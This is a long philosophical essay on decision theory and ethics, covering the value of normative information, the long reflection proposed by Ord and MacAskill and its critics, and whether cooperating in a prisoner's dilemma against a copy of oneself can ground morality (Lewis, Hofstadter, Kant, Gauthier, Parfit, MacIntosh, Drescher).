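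So a person who thinks that caution of this kind might be rational can't always value both information about norms and information about the world. This holds even if they think such caution is very unlikely to be rational, because a small credence is enough to break a tie. Russell considers giving up either commitment, and considers whether the conflict weakens the case for both, but does not choose between these responses. The value of information about the world seems harder to give up, because people can check how often a weather forecast has helped them, while nobody has a similar record for oracles that know the correct attitude to risk.

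Rita's case also assumes that exactly one of the two rules is correct. On Buchak's view, reasonable people may differ in their attitudes to risk, so the oracle might answer that both rules are permissible. A normative anti-realist would expect it to say that neither is correct. The oracle could still tell Rita which rule she would accept after long reflection, but she would need a reason to let that future preference decide what she does today.

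### Whether "find out first" is neutral

Ahmed and Salow propose the safer principle that rational people make their act depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. They don't have to learn the answer to do this. A follower of EDT could leave instructions with a machine that looks inside the opaque box and then chooses for them. They could tell it to take only the opaque box whatever is in it, so using the machine can't leave them worse off than choosing for themselves. A follower of the risk-weighted rule could tell the machine to take the sure 23 however the first coin lands. The principle doesn't depend on expected utility. It holds for anyone who ranks their options, because adding options to a list never makes the best one worse.

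But this principle doesn't tell Rita whether to ask the oracle. If a machine could consult the oracle for her, she could give it one of four instructions, including "gamble whatever the answer" and "keep the sticker whatever the answer". Under expected utility the best instruction is to gamble regardless, and under the risk-weighted rule it is to keep the sticker regardless. She would tell the machine to follow the oracle only if she evaluated each possibility by whichever rule is correct in that possibility. That may well be the right way to evaluate them, but it is a further claim about how to choose under uncertainty, which people who disagree about decision theory can also dispute.

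"Find out first" is therefore a substantive principle, although it is good advice in most ordinary decisions. It can also have moral force when someone else bears the risk. Suppose Tessa could order a free test before treating Ann, but refused because a cautious decision rule favored treating her without the result. Ann's parents could fairly ask why their daughter's treatment should depend on such a rule.

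## The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity should spend a period working out what is valuable before it takes steps it can't undo, such as settling other galaxies. They call this period the long reflection. The proposal follows the advice to find out before deciding, but the questions are ones people have disagreed about for thousands of years, and the decision would affect everyone who lives afterwards.

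### What Ord and MacAskill propose

*What is existential security*, a forum post about Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), describes the three phases of his plan. People first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next, and after it people set out to achieve that potential. Ord sets a demanding standard for security because small risks add up. At a constant 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk began at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be

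0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90 per cent.

MacAskill described the long reflection in two interviews from 2018, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Once the risk of extinction was close to zero, perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without committing civilisation to any one plan. MacAskill compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. In the other interview he suggested a million years, while Ord suggested centuries or more. AI systems could contribute arguments, but people would keep the final judgement, at least for a long time. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

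MacAskill has since loosened the proposal. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests ways to keep options open while companies and governments develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Countries could delay large-scale settlement of space, slow AI development itself, and attach expiry dates to new global institutions. His precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite project that ran under interim agreements for several years before permanent ones came into force. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026) introduced the term "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is now only one form that viatopia might take, and it doesn't have to be long, because AI could do a vast amount of thinking in a short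 time.

MacAskill's expectations about where reflection leads have changed too. In 2018 he hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that widespread convergence is unlikely even under good conditions, and that a very good future is more likely to come from trade between groups with different values, provided they don't threaten one another. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, but after working through these arguments he puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

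### The argument and its premises

The case for waiting combines claims of several kinds.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People are probably making serious mistakes about what is valuable. | Ethical, with support from history |
| Judgement after a long reflection will be better. | Empirical as far as it concerns knowledge and reasoning, ethical as far as it concerns what "better" means |
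| Waiting costs little compared with what is at stake. | Empirical about the time available, ethical about whose losses count |
| The good options will still be open at the end, and people will take them. | Empirical |
| People should weigh these considerations by expected value. | Decision-theoretic |

To support the first premise, MacAskill cites Aristotle, who devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first without a comparable blind spot.

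We can see how the other premises fit together by giving them numbers. Let p be the chance that humanity would choose a very good future if it acted now, and q the chance that it would choose one after reflection. Let s be the chance that this option survives the wait, and c the share of the future's value that the delay uses up. If any other future is worth nothing, waiting has the higher expected value when

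s × q × (1 − c) > p.

Suppose that p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, and that value would accumulate evenly over the billion years for which MacAskill thinks Earth might last. Waiting 10,000 years then makes c equal to 0.00001, and waiting is better if s is above about 0.4. Waiting a million years raises this threshold only to 0.4004. On these assumptions, the length of the delay matters much less than whether reflection improves people's judgement and whether anyone will be in a position to act on it.

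Good's theorem about free information doesn't establish the conclusion, because it assumes that whoever learns the answer will keep choosing as they do now, and the people who finish a 10,000-year reflection would not be the people who began it.

The last premise can change the conclusion even when people agree about everything else. Suppose acting now is certain to bring a future worth 40, while waiting has an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 60 and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster worth nothing. Waiting has an expected value of 48. For someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, with r(p) = p², waiting is worth only 0.8² × 60 = 38.4, so they would act now. The same attitude would favour waiting if acting now were the option that risked disaster. Caution therefore doesn't always favour the long reflection, although its supporters often present it as the cautious course.

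MacAskill defines viatopia in terms of expected value. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. A society with equal chances of the best outcome and a worthless one would qualify, though someone with the risk function r(p) = p² would value its prospects at only a quarter of the best. For people who doubt that value comes in measurable amounts, MacAskill offers another definition, which this society would not meet because it requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome.

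### Who bears the cost of waiting

MacAskill presents the proposal as one that people with very different values can support. Intelligence, empathy, knowledge and cooperation seem useful on almost any moral view, and he compares them to Rawls's primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. But people with different moral views disagree about the wait itself.

Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that 10,000 years is about 500 generations. Many of these people would have to give up benefits such as new technologies for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Treatments that stop ageing are an example. One participant in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* doubts that anybody could fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding whatever extends life beyond 120 until philosophers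 decide whether an ageless society is desirable. Everyone who died during such a ban would have lost something that no later discovery could return. Someone who thinks that people have strong claims to life-saving treatment will regard the ban as a wrong, however little it reduces the total value of the future.

Utilitarians who count all future lives equally can accept the delay most easily, even though they also see it as a loss, since fewer people exist in each century without settlements in space. Nick Bostrom has argued that because the future could be so large, it is worth waiting millennia to reduce existential risk by even a small amount. Another participant in the discussion extends this to values, arguing that building a superintelligence with the values people held in 2025 might be an existential catastrophe by the standards of wiser descendants. This argument has much less force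 for someone whose main concern is the people alive now.

A similar question applies to animals. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, people slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. At that rate, they would kill 700 trillion during a wait of 10,000 years. The long reflection's supporters don't intend this. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, Ord (2020) writes that injustices to people, and to animals in the meat industry, must end. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that humanity might deal with poverty on the way to the reflection. These supporters want to postpone only choices that close off options for civilisation as a whole, which closing factory farms would not do.

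This is a good answer to the charge that the proposal puts reform on hold. But death is irreversible for the person or chicken that dies. Supporters who would allow reversible reforms but hold back treatments for ageing have to treat the loss of civilisation's options as more serious than the loss of an individual's life. Many people would agree, but this is one of the ethical questions that the reflection is supposed to consider.

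### Whether the options stay open

Stocker also argues that people can't become safe without first making the choices they meant to postpone. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, they might need a world government or a single dominant power. To reflect well, they might need to enhance their own minds, but whether to do that is one of the main questions they would be reflecting on.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Robin Hanson (2021) thinks the problem is wider than this. Many small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within decades to changes that would be too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger global control than preventing a nuclear war. People might also come to prefer the static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

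One participant in the discussion of Hanson's article replied that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, if they are reversible in principle. Another pointed out that if we ignore how hard a change is to reverse, almost nothing except extinction counts as irreversible. MacAskill's expiry dates are a more practical answer. An agreement on space that lapses after 20 years unless its members renew it is less likely to become a permanent world government. Somebody still has to make sure it lapses, and a body strong enough to stop every country from settling space might also be strong enough to renew its own mandate.

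Lukas Gloor makes a different objection, in a passage that MichaelA quotes. It concerns moral views that focus mainly on preventing very bad futures, which Gloor calls downside-focused. Supporters of the option-value argument say that people who hold such views should still prioritize preventing extinction, because wiser descendants could decide not to settle space if they concluded that the risk of suffering was too great, whereas extinction would leave nobody to decide. Gloor replies that the option to stop is least useful when careful, compassionate descendants are in charge, since they would already have avoided most of the worst outcomes, and that nobody will use it if such people are not in charge.

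Suppose that careful altruists end up in control with a probability of 0.4, and that the expected amount of suffering is 1 unit if they do and 10 units if they don't. The total expectation is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 units.

If the altruists decided to stay on Earth, and this prevented all the suffering in the futures they controlled, expected suffering would fall only to 6. Raising their chance of control to 0.5 would reduce it to 5.5, even if they never chose to stay. On these figures, someone with a downside-focused view should care more about who makes the decisions than about ensuring that someone does.

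Gloor gives option value some weight. Some risks would remain even after a careful reflection, and descendants who knew more might discover that failing to act would cause more suffering than acting. If many people eventually came to believe that a large future was very valuable, the future would probably also be better by that standard than it looks today. Gloor therefore thinks the argument matters for someone with substantial credence in that view, but that a credence of a few per cent is not enough to make preventing extinction the top priority.

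A defender of the long reflection can accept most of this. The objection applies to people who would prevent extinction and leave everything else to their descendants, whereas MacAskill's list for 2025 begins with preventing autocracy. But the defender then has to say which motives future decision-makers should have. "Keep power away from people who would use it cruelly" is better advice than "keep the options open", which sounds neutral, but giving it means taking a moral position.

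### Idealised values

A believer in moral facts can think of the reflection as a very long research project. If there are no such facts, it is less obvious what people would be looking for. Gloor says in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that people can still be right or wrong about their idealised values, the values they would have if they were perfectly wise and informed.

To give this phrase a definite meaning, we have to describe a reflection procedure. It consists of an environment, which determines what someone can do while reflecting, and a strategy, which determines how they use those opportunities. In Gloor's favourite environment, the person lives somewhere pleasant, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that is as neutral about values as possible. They can talk to simulated philosophers, or run copies of themselves that encountered the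 same ideas in a different order and read the copies' reports. When they finish, they give the adviser a precise statement of what they value.

A person reflecting on their values can follow a conservative strategy, which protects the convictions they already have, or an open-minded one, which involves learning as much as possible before forming any. Under moral realism, the time to form a conviction is when one can see that it is correct, but without moral facts there may be no such moment. If small changes to the process of reflection would lead the same person to very different conclusions, their values are under-defined and don't determine a single answer. Wei Dai's list separates the subjectivist from the moral anti-realist by whether this happens.

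Gloor believes that people partly discover their idealised values and partly create them, because nobody can set up a reflection procedure without making judgement calls. Years of solitude might distort a person's thinking, but any companions would influence it too. While someone reflects in the mansion, the outside world is paused, so there is nobody to rescue from poverty and no factory farm to close. A person who would have devoted their life to an urgent cause outside might never develop that commitment there. Gloor infers that no reflection strategy is best for everyone. If people are competent to make these judgement calls before they start reflecting, they may also be competent to form some moral convictions then, and so need not leave every question until later.

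Moorhouse and MacAskill describe similar gaps as "free parameters". One person may give more weight to their original intuitions and another to simple theories. People may also differ in how far they are willing to move from their present preferences. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences contain the most happiness. Broad agreement today is weak evidence that people would eventually reach the same views. Two people who each walk 10 metres from the same spot are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart.

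Someone who accepts all this still has reason to reflect, since reflection can correct factual errors, expose contradictions and show which convictions survive unfamiliar arguments. But they have a weaker reason to support a reflection by humanity as a whole. A realist can be glad to be overruled by descendants who know more about the good. An anti-realist who wants the future to be guided by their own idealised values has to ask whether other people's reflection will lead to similar values. They might still support it out of respect for other people's wishes or to avoid conflict, but both motives depend on what they already value.

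### Starting from different decision theories

MacAskill wants viatopia to arrange deliberation so that better arguments win. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks the plan requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) so convincing that everyone accepts it. Disagreements about decision theory show how hard this could be, because people use their own decision theory to judge whether to change it.

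Suppose two people have the same ends and information, but one follows CDT and the other follows EDT. After long reflection, each will adopt a permanent rule for choosing. They will then face Newcomb's problem twice, each time with a different predictor who is 99 per cent accurate. The first predictor filled the boxes last year. The second will fill another pair next year, after studying the rule the person has adopted.

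The follower of CDT sees that a one-boxing rule would cause the second predictor to expect one-boxing, which raises the expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. But last year's boxes are already full or empty, and taking only one of them would give up $1,000. This person therefore adopts a rule of taking one box when the forecast comes after the rule and both when it came before. The follower of EDT adopts a rule of always taking one box, because adopting it is also good evidence about last year's boxes. The EDT follower's rule loses $1,000 by the standards of CDT, and the CDT follower's rule loses $979,000 in expectation by the standards of EDT. More time would not obviously help, since neither person has overlooked a fact or miscalculated.

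The designers of a shared reflection must therefore decide how to treat such disagreements, and their decision can determine the result. A panel that ends up almost sure of CDT will follow CDT if it must act on the more probable theory, but may follow EDT if it must maximise expected choiceworthiness. The panel's credences might also depend on whether the designers allowed verdicts about particular cases to count as evidence, as the usual version of reflective equilibrium does.

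Even a rule that everyone must hear all the available evidence favors some decision theories over others. People who give extra weight to bad outcomes can have reason to refuse free information, and so can followers of evidential decision theory who are offered a look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Designers who require these people to take the information have already rejected part of what they believe about rational choice.

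The designers could instead run several procedures side by side, act on any conclusions the procedures share and look for a compromise on the rest. In 2018 MacAskill imagined such a compromise about ends, in which some parts of civilisation pursue art and flourishing and others pursue pure bliss. Running several procedures would reduce the influence of any one starting point. But the groups would have to bargain without knowing what the others would do or how the bargain would turn out, and their decision theories may recommend different ways of bargaining. A realist about decision theory would add that some of the procedures lead people into error, and that compromising with those procedures is not obviously an improvement.

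### Declining to wait

Suppose a company is ready to launch probes that will settle distant galaxies, and refuses to wait. One view is that its directors are being irrational. If they care about making the future good, are unsure what that involves, would lose little by waiting and believe in maximising expected value, they are choosing a poor means to their own ends. This criticism doesn't depend on what they think is good, which is why the long reflection can seem like neutral advice.

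But it applies only to people who meet all of those conditions. Directors who are confident of their values, who think that waiting carries the greater risk of disaster, or who mainly want to own galaxies may be making no mistake. Stocker observes that if the rewards for being first are large enough, breaking the reflection is selfishly rational, and that the more people expect somebody to break it, the less each of them gains by waiting. If the requirement to wait comes only from rationality, directors who fail to wait are also making no more than a mistake, and that mistake gives others no complaint against them.

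The same is true of someone who declines to reflect on their own values. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a person buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer might suspect that after countless years of reflection they would see no justification for giving their partner's interests special importance. Buying the present anyway doesn't seem to frustrate any of their ends, unless they also want to do whatever their more reflective self would recommend.

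The alternative view is that the company would be acting wrongly. Its directors would be deciding a question that concerns everyone and imposing the risk of error on people who had not agreed to it, much as Tessa would if she refused a free test before treating Ann. On this view, their confidence doesn't excuse them, and others may blame them and perhaps stop them. This seems the better account of the proposal, because the reflection would fail unless nearly everybody took part, including people with no selfish reason to.

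Its supporters then have to enforce a moral claim before the reflection that is meant to examine such claims. They also owe an answer to people who would die waiting for forbidden treatments, and who never agreed to that risk either. MacAskill's temporary commitments would help, since a ban that lapses after 20 years imposes less on people than one that lasts until philosophers agree. Such a ban would still rest on a claim about what people owe one another, and those who reject that claim may understand the argument for waiting perfectly well. In the discussion of Hanson's article, a participant suggests that Hanson opposes the long reflection because he doesn't want to steer the future by present human values. In a reply evidently written by Hanson, he says that he does have values, and that the world of emulated human brains described in his book *The Age of Em* contains more of what he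 values than the present world does.

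## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself

Companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma if each could gain by launching its probes early, whatever the others did, but all of them would prefer that nobody launched. In the standard game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The players need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally.

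Suppose somebody copies Nora atom for atom and puts her and the copy in separate rooms to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each wants only to maximize her own payoff.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nora cooperates | 1 each | Nora −1, copy 2 |
| Nora defects | Nora 2, copy −1 | 0 each |

### When CDT and EDT disagree

Let q be Nora's probability, before she chooses, that the copy will cooperate. Under CDT, cooperating is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1, and defecting is worth q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0.

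A follower of EDT uses the probability p that the copy will choose as she does. Cooperating is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, and defecting is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p. Cooperating is better when

2p − 1 > 2 − 2p

p > 0.75.

An exact copy in an identical room will almost certainly match Nora's choice. If p is 0.99, she can expect 0.98 from cooperating and 0.02 from defecting.

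David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ only in inessential details. In his version, each prisoner may take or leave $1,000, and gets a further $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves their thousand. The other prisoner replaces the predictor. The problem requires only a process that the chooser can't affect and that tends to match their choice, and this process can happen before or after they choose.

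Lewis shows that CDT and EDT recommend different choices when the players' choices match with an average reliability above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller prize divided by that of the larger. With prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 50.05 per cent, as in Newcomb's problem. In Nora's game, she gains 1 by defecting, whatever the copy does, and 2 if the copy cooperates, so r is ½ and the threshold is 75 per cent. Lewis uses an average because an opponent may match one choice more reliably than the other. Someone who always defects matches Nora every time she defects and never when she cooperates. The average is then 50 per cent, so EDT recommends defecting.

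Lewis wanted to stop people from dismissing Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But in many ordinary dilemmas the temptation to defect is large compared with the benefit of the other person's cooperation, and strangers aren't very similar. If Nora's opponent matched her only 60 per cent of the time, she should defect according to both theories. Lewis accepts that the theories agree in such cases. He would defect even against a perfect replica, because the replica will betray him or not regardless of what he does.

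P. A. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects Lewis's comparison. Whether or not Lewis is right, the two cases differ in a way that matters for ethics, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has nothing at stake, while Nora's cooperation is worth 2 to her copy.

### Whether cooperating is moral or prudent

Cooperation looks generous to an onlooker, and would look generous to a follower of CDT, because Nora gives up 1 so that the copy can have 2 more. But a follower of EDT expects to get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so she doesn't think she is giving up anything. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* excludes generosity by imagining a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. If that system cooperates, it has the same kind of reason as someone who takes one box to get a million dollars.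 Similarly, the shopkeeper in Kant's example charges fair prices only to keep his customers, so he acts for his own sake even though other people benefit.

Suppose instead that Nora cares about the copy and values each unit it gains at w units of her own. Cooperating lowers Nora's payoff by 1 and raises the copy's by 2, whatever the copy does. Even a follower of CDT will therefore cooperate if w is above ½. The forum essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that people with altruistic feelings don't really face the payoffs in the table. If w is 1, Nora values mutual cooperation at 2, mutual defection at 0, and either mixed outcome at 1, so she should cooperate under every decision theory.

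Nora and her exact copy can disagree about which outcome is best only because each wants the payoff for herself. If their only goal were for as many people as possible to recover from malaria, they would rank the four outcomes the same way.

Cooperating with a copy is therefore a moral act if Nora does it out of concern for the copy, and a prudent one if she does it because she is selfish and accepts EDT. If she is selfish and defects, EDT implies that she has made a serious mistake. It is harder to say that she has wronged the copy, who has almost certainly done the same to her for the same reason.

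### Superrationality

*Notes on can you control the past*, a commentary on Carlsmith's essay, points out that the other player needs to share only the algorithm that makes this decision, not Nora's whole mind. Two people who would draw different pictures might still settle a prisoner's dilemma by the same reasoning. FDT is about shared procedures of this kind, and Schwarz notes that it also recommends cooperating with a twin.

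Douglas Hofstadter applied the idea to anyone who reasons well enough. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, he described superrational players, who are rational, believe that the other players are equally rational, and take this into account when they choose. If the game has a correct answer, they will all find it and make the same choice. They therefore need to compare only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for everyone.

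Lewis also believes that two perfectly rational players would choose alike, but he thinks they would both defect. To get from "we will choose alike" to "I should cooperate", a player has to treat their own choice as a reason to expect the same from the other, which CDT forbids. Hofstadter's argument is therefore a reason to cooperate only for people who already reject CDT. Lewis also notes that the correlation does not have to come from rationality, since two players may choose alike because they are irrational in the same way.

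Hofstadter tried a version of the game on 20 friends and acquaintances, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all the others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator made the same choice as 5 of the other 19 players, and each defector made the same choice as 13. The average of these two rates is about 47 per cent, no better than chance. A defender of the argument for cooperating can say that these people weren't superrational, but then the argument applies only to players who have good evidence that their opponents are.

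### Kant's universal law

An article in The New York Review of Books considers two thieves who each get four years in prison if both confess and two if both stay silent. It first applies the golden rule, under which each thief should act as he hopes the other will, so neither confesses. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will to become universal laws. His test seems to give the same answer, because neither thief could want everyone to confess.

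Kant's test differs from superrationality when the players' choices are uncorrelated. If Nora plays against a stranger who matches her choice half the time, she can expect 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so a superrational player defects. That probability doesn't matter in Kant's test, where Nora considers what would happen if everyone acted on her principle, whether or not anyone else will. Brinca, in *Are Kant's categorical imperative and instrumental rationality incompatible?*, likewise finds that the two prescribe different acts when people play only once. They agree under the conditions of the folk theorem, a result about repeated games in which players can respond to others' earlier moves.

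A Kantian could adopt the principle of cooperating only with people who will cooperate too, and so avoid being exploited. But this principle would require Nora to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate whatever she does. A superrational player would defect against that person, because the person's choice doesn't depend on the player's.

Superrationality and Kantian ethics also differ over third parties. Suppose Nora and her copy are the two thieves and plan to rob somebody else once they are free. Under superrationality they should keep silent, since only what the players want counts. A Kantian would also have to ask whether they could will the robbery as a universal law.

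### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier set out his derivation of morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). It doesn't depend on copies or on correlated choices. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is rational to maximise one's own expected utility.
2. People who do so in every choice, whom Gauthier calls straightforward maximisers, defect against one another.
3. A constrained maximiser is disposed to do her part in a joint plan, provided that she would benefit if everyone followed it and that it is close to what rational bargainers would agree on.
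4. People can often tell who has this disposition, and constrained maximisers cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate in return.
5. It is therefore rational to become a constrained maximiser.
6. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
7. The plans that rational bargainers would agree on are, more or less, the requirements of morality.

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets aside the details of bargaining, because in a simple dilemma any sensible bargain is for both people to cooperate. A constrained maximiser who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p expects 2p − 1 from cooperating. She compares this with 0, her payoff if nobody cooperated, so she cooperates if p is above 50 per cent. A straightforward maximiser compares the same 2p − 1 with the 2p he expects from defecting, so he defects.

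Whether it pays to be a constrained maximiser depends on how well people judge one another. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise both defect. Straightforward maximisers manage to pass for constrained ones 20 per cent of the time. In a random meeting, a constrained maximiser can expect

½ × 0.8 × 1 + ½ × 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3,

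while a straightforward maximiser can expect ½ × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2. If straightforward maximisers could fool people 30 per cent of the time, the figures would be 0.25 and 0.3, and it would be better to be one of them. Gauthier's argument thus gives a person less reason to be moral the better they are at deceiving others.

That is an awkward result, but the sixth step is weaker still, because it can fail even when nobody can deceive anyone.

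### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a well-known case of Parfit's, someone is stranded in a desert with no money on them. A driver offers to take them to town if they will pay $1,000 afterwards. The driver is selfish and excellent at reading faces, and will leave them there unless they really are going to pay.

It is better to be a person who will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. But once the hitchhiker reaches town, keeping the money can't put them back in the desert, so CDT recommends keeping it. EDT does too, because the hitchhiker already knows that the driver has rescued them, and paying would not be evidence of any further benefit. A follower of EDT who would cooperate with a copy therefore dies in the desert, unless they can bind themselves to pay. FDT recommends paying, because the driver's decision depended on how the hitchhiker would choose in town.

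Everyone can agree that the disposition to pay is worth having, but Gauthier also needs the payment itself to be rational. Parfit gave a reason to doubt that the second claim follows from the first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber can't influence him with threats. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence isn't.

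In *Preference's Progress*, Duncan MacIntosh (1991) argues that Gauthier's own standard counts against him. In Gauthier's account of the dilemma, people form their dispositions, judge each other's, and then choose. A cooperative disposition is useful only while it can influence the other player. Once the other player has chosen, the most useful disposition is to defect, so someone who picks dispositions by their usefulness should switch. Likewise, the hitchhiker should switch on arriving in town.

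Gauthier could reply that only a disposition that will not change can convince the driver. MacIntosh answers that if the hitchhiker can't change it, the disposition merely causes the payment and doesn't make it rational. If they can change it, then by Gauthier's principle they should. Treating the earlier commitment as decisive doesn't help, because the hitchhiker could make another on arrival that would better suit their new circumstances.

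This seems right as a criticism of Gauthier, who starts from the orthodox view of rationality, but it isn't an argument against FDT. FDT's defenders reject that view and judge the payment as part of a policy, as they do in MacAskill's bomb case.

Most people would say that the hitchhiker should pay because they promised to. Unlike the other reasons, this moral one doesn't depend on how well the driver reads faces, so someone who fooled a gullible driver and never meant to pay would still owe the money.

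### MacIntosh's change of preferences

MacIntosh thinks that selfish people can reach cooperation without Gauthier's principle if they change what they want. Suppose Nora comes to value cooperating for its own sake with anyone who shares this preference, and doing so is worth an extra 2 to her. When she meets such a person, she values mutual cooperation at 3 and defecting against a cooperator at 2. If the other person defects, cooperating is worth 1 to her and defecting 0. She cooperates because that is best by her new preferences, and even CDT recommends it. If the players can see each other's preferences, and each will adopt the new ones only if the other does, both gain by the change, since each gets 1 instead of 0 by their original preferences.

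On this account, a set of preferences is rational to have if no other set would do more to satisfy it. Nora's original preferences fail this test because she satisfies them better by replacing them. Her new preferences pass it even after the other player has cooperated, since returning to her old ones would lead her to defect, which is worth only 2 instead of 3 by her new preferences. The account's advantage over Gauthier's theory is that she still has reason to keep her new preferences at this point. Similarly, a hitchhiker who has come to prefer paying to keeping the $1,000 has no reason to get rid of that preference on arrival.

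People can't usually acquire a preference just by seeing that it would be useful, although they can sometimes cultivate one through habit or the company they keep. If Nora follows CDT, she would also have had to change her preferences before she was copied. Once the copy exists, changing her own preferences won't change the copy's, so she has no reason to do it.

The method also isn't specifically moral. In related work on nuclear deterrence, MacIntosh asks whether someone who hates harm can rationally threaten retaliation, and rationally carry it out if the threat fails. If acquiring a desire to retaliate can be useful, the test that supports becoming cooperative could also support becoming someone who would kill millions of people to no purpose. We need some other standard to say that only the first change is an improvement.

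### Drescher's derivation

The computer scientist Gary Drescher also begins with self-interest in *Good and Real* (2006), but his argument relies on the connection between one person's choice and another's. He presents it informally in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009).

Drescher starts by explaining what choosing is. In his example, a creature in a deterministic world has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It works out what would happen if it went each way, and goes towards the fruit. He considers this a real choice, even though the creature could not have done anything else given how its world began, just as adding up a column of numbers is real addition even though the total is inevitable.

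The next step is that people can choose for the sake of things they don't cause. Drescher defines a property that a state of the universe has if the laws of physics imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later. If he would like the universe to have had this property a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand now, although this doesn't change or cause anything in the past. According to Drescher, the same relation holds between taking one box and finding a million dollars in it, and is a reason to take one box even when the million is already visible. Clark, in a review that shares the title *Good and Real* with Drescher's book, says that Drescher calls this a "subjunctive means-end relation", and admits that the argument hadn't become intuitive to him on a first reading.

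Drescher then considers a prisoner's dilemma between two players who can both find the correct answer and know this about each other. Each can reason that the other will reach the same answer, whatever it is, as if they were both working out the same sum, so both cooperate.

Finally, the person one helps need not be the person who helps in return. A's decision whether to help a stranger, B, may match C's decision whether to help A, even if C will never hear of A's decision or has already helped A. This step brings Drescher close to the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated in similar situations.

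Drescher's example of the raised hand does not fully support his argument. Whether the universe had the property he describes a billion years ago is a fact about his hand today, described in terms of the past. Whether the million dollars is there is a separate fact. The predictor links the two, but a follower of CDT denies that this link should count when one imagines choosing differently. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, people normally hold the past fixed when they imagine acting differently. Drescher replies that this may be the wrong theory to use for making choices.

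Logic alone doesn't determine what the twin would have done if the program had cooperated. If we know that a deterministic program defects, supposing that it cooperates creates a contradiction, from which we can derive both that its twin would have cooperated too and that the twin would have defected anyway. Drescher acknowledges that he is offering intuitions about test cases in place of a formal theory. DiGiovanni would not accept those intuitions as evidence.

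The weakest premise is that ordinary people's choices are similar enough for the argument to apply to them. In Drescher's version of the dilemma, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator nothing. Defecting gains a player only $1, while the other's cooperation is worth $99, so by Lewis's formula a match of just over 50.5 per cent is enough to favour cooperating. But morality often requires a larger sacrifice relative to the benefit. If helping costs $60 and the same help would be worth $100 to receive, the average match has to be above 80 per cent. Drescher acknowledges that his argument assumes perfectly rational people who know that others are perfectly rational, and that he knows of no satisfactory way to extend it to anyone else.

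### Those who cannot reciprocate

A newborn, a fish on a hook and a person in the last stages of dementia can't return a favour, and their behaviour isn't evidence of how anybody will treat us. If these arguments were the basis of morality, they should explain why it is wrong to hurt such beings.

Gauthier's argument does not protect those who have nothing to offer. His bargainers know who they are and what they can contribute, and they gain nothing by making concessions to someone who cannot benefit them in return. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Parents may still protect a child they love, which leaves an unloved child without protection. MacIntosh's theory has the same gap, because a selfish person would not satisfy their present preferences any better by starting to care about fish.

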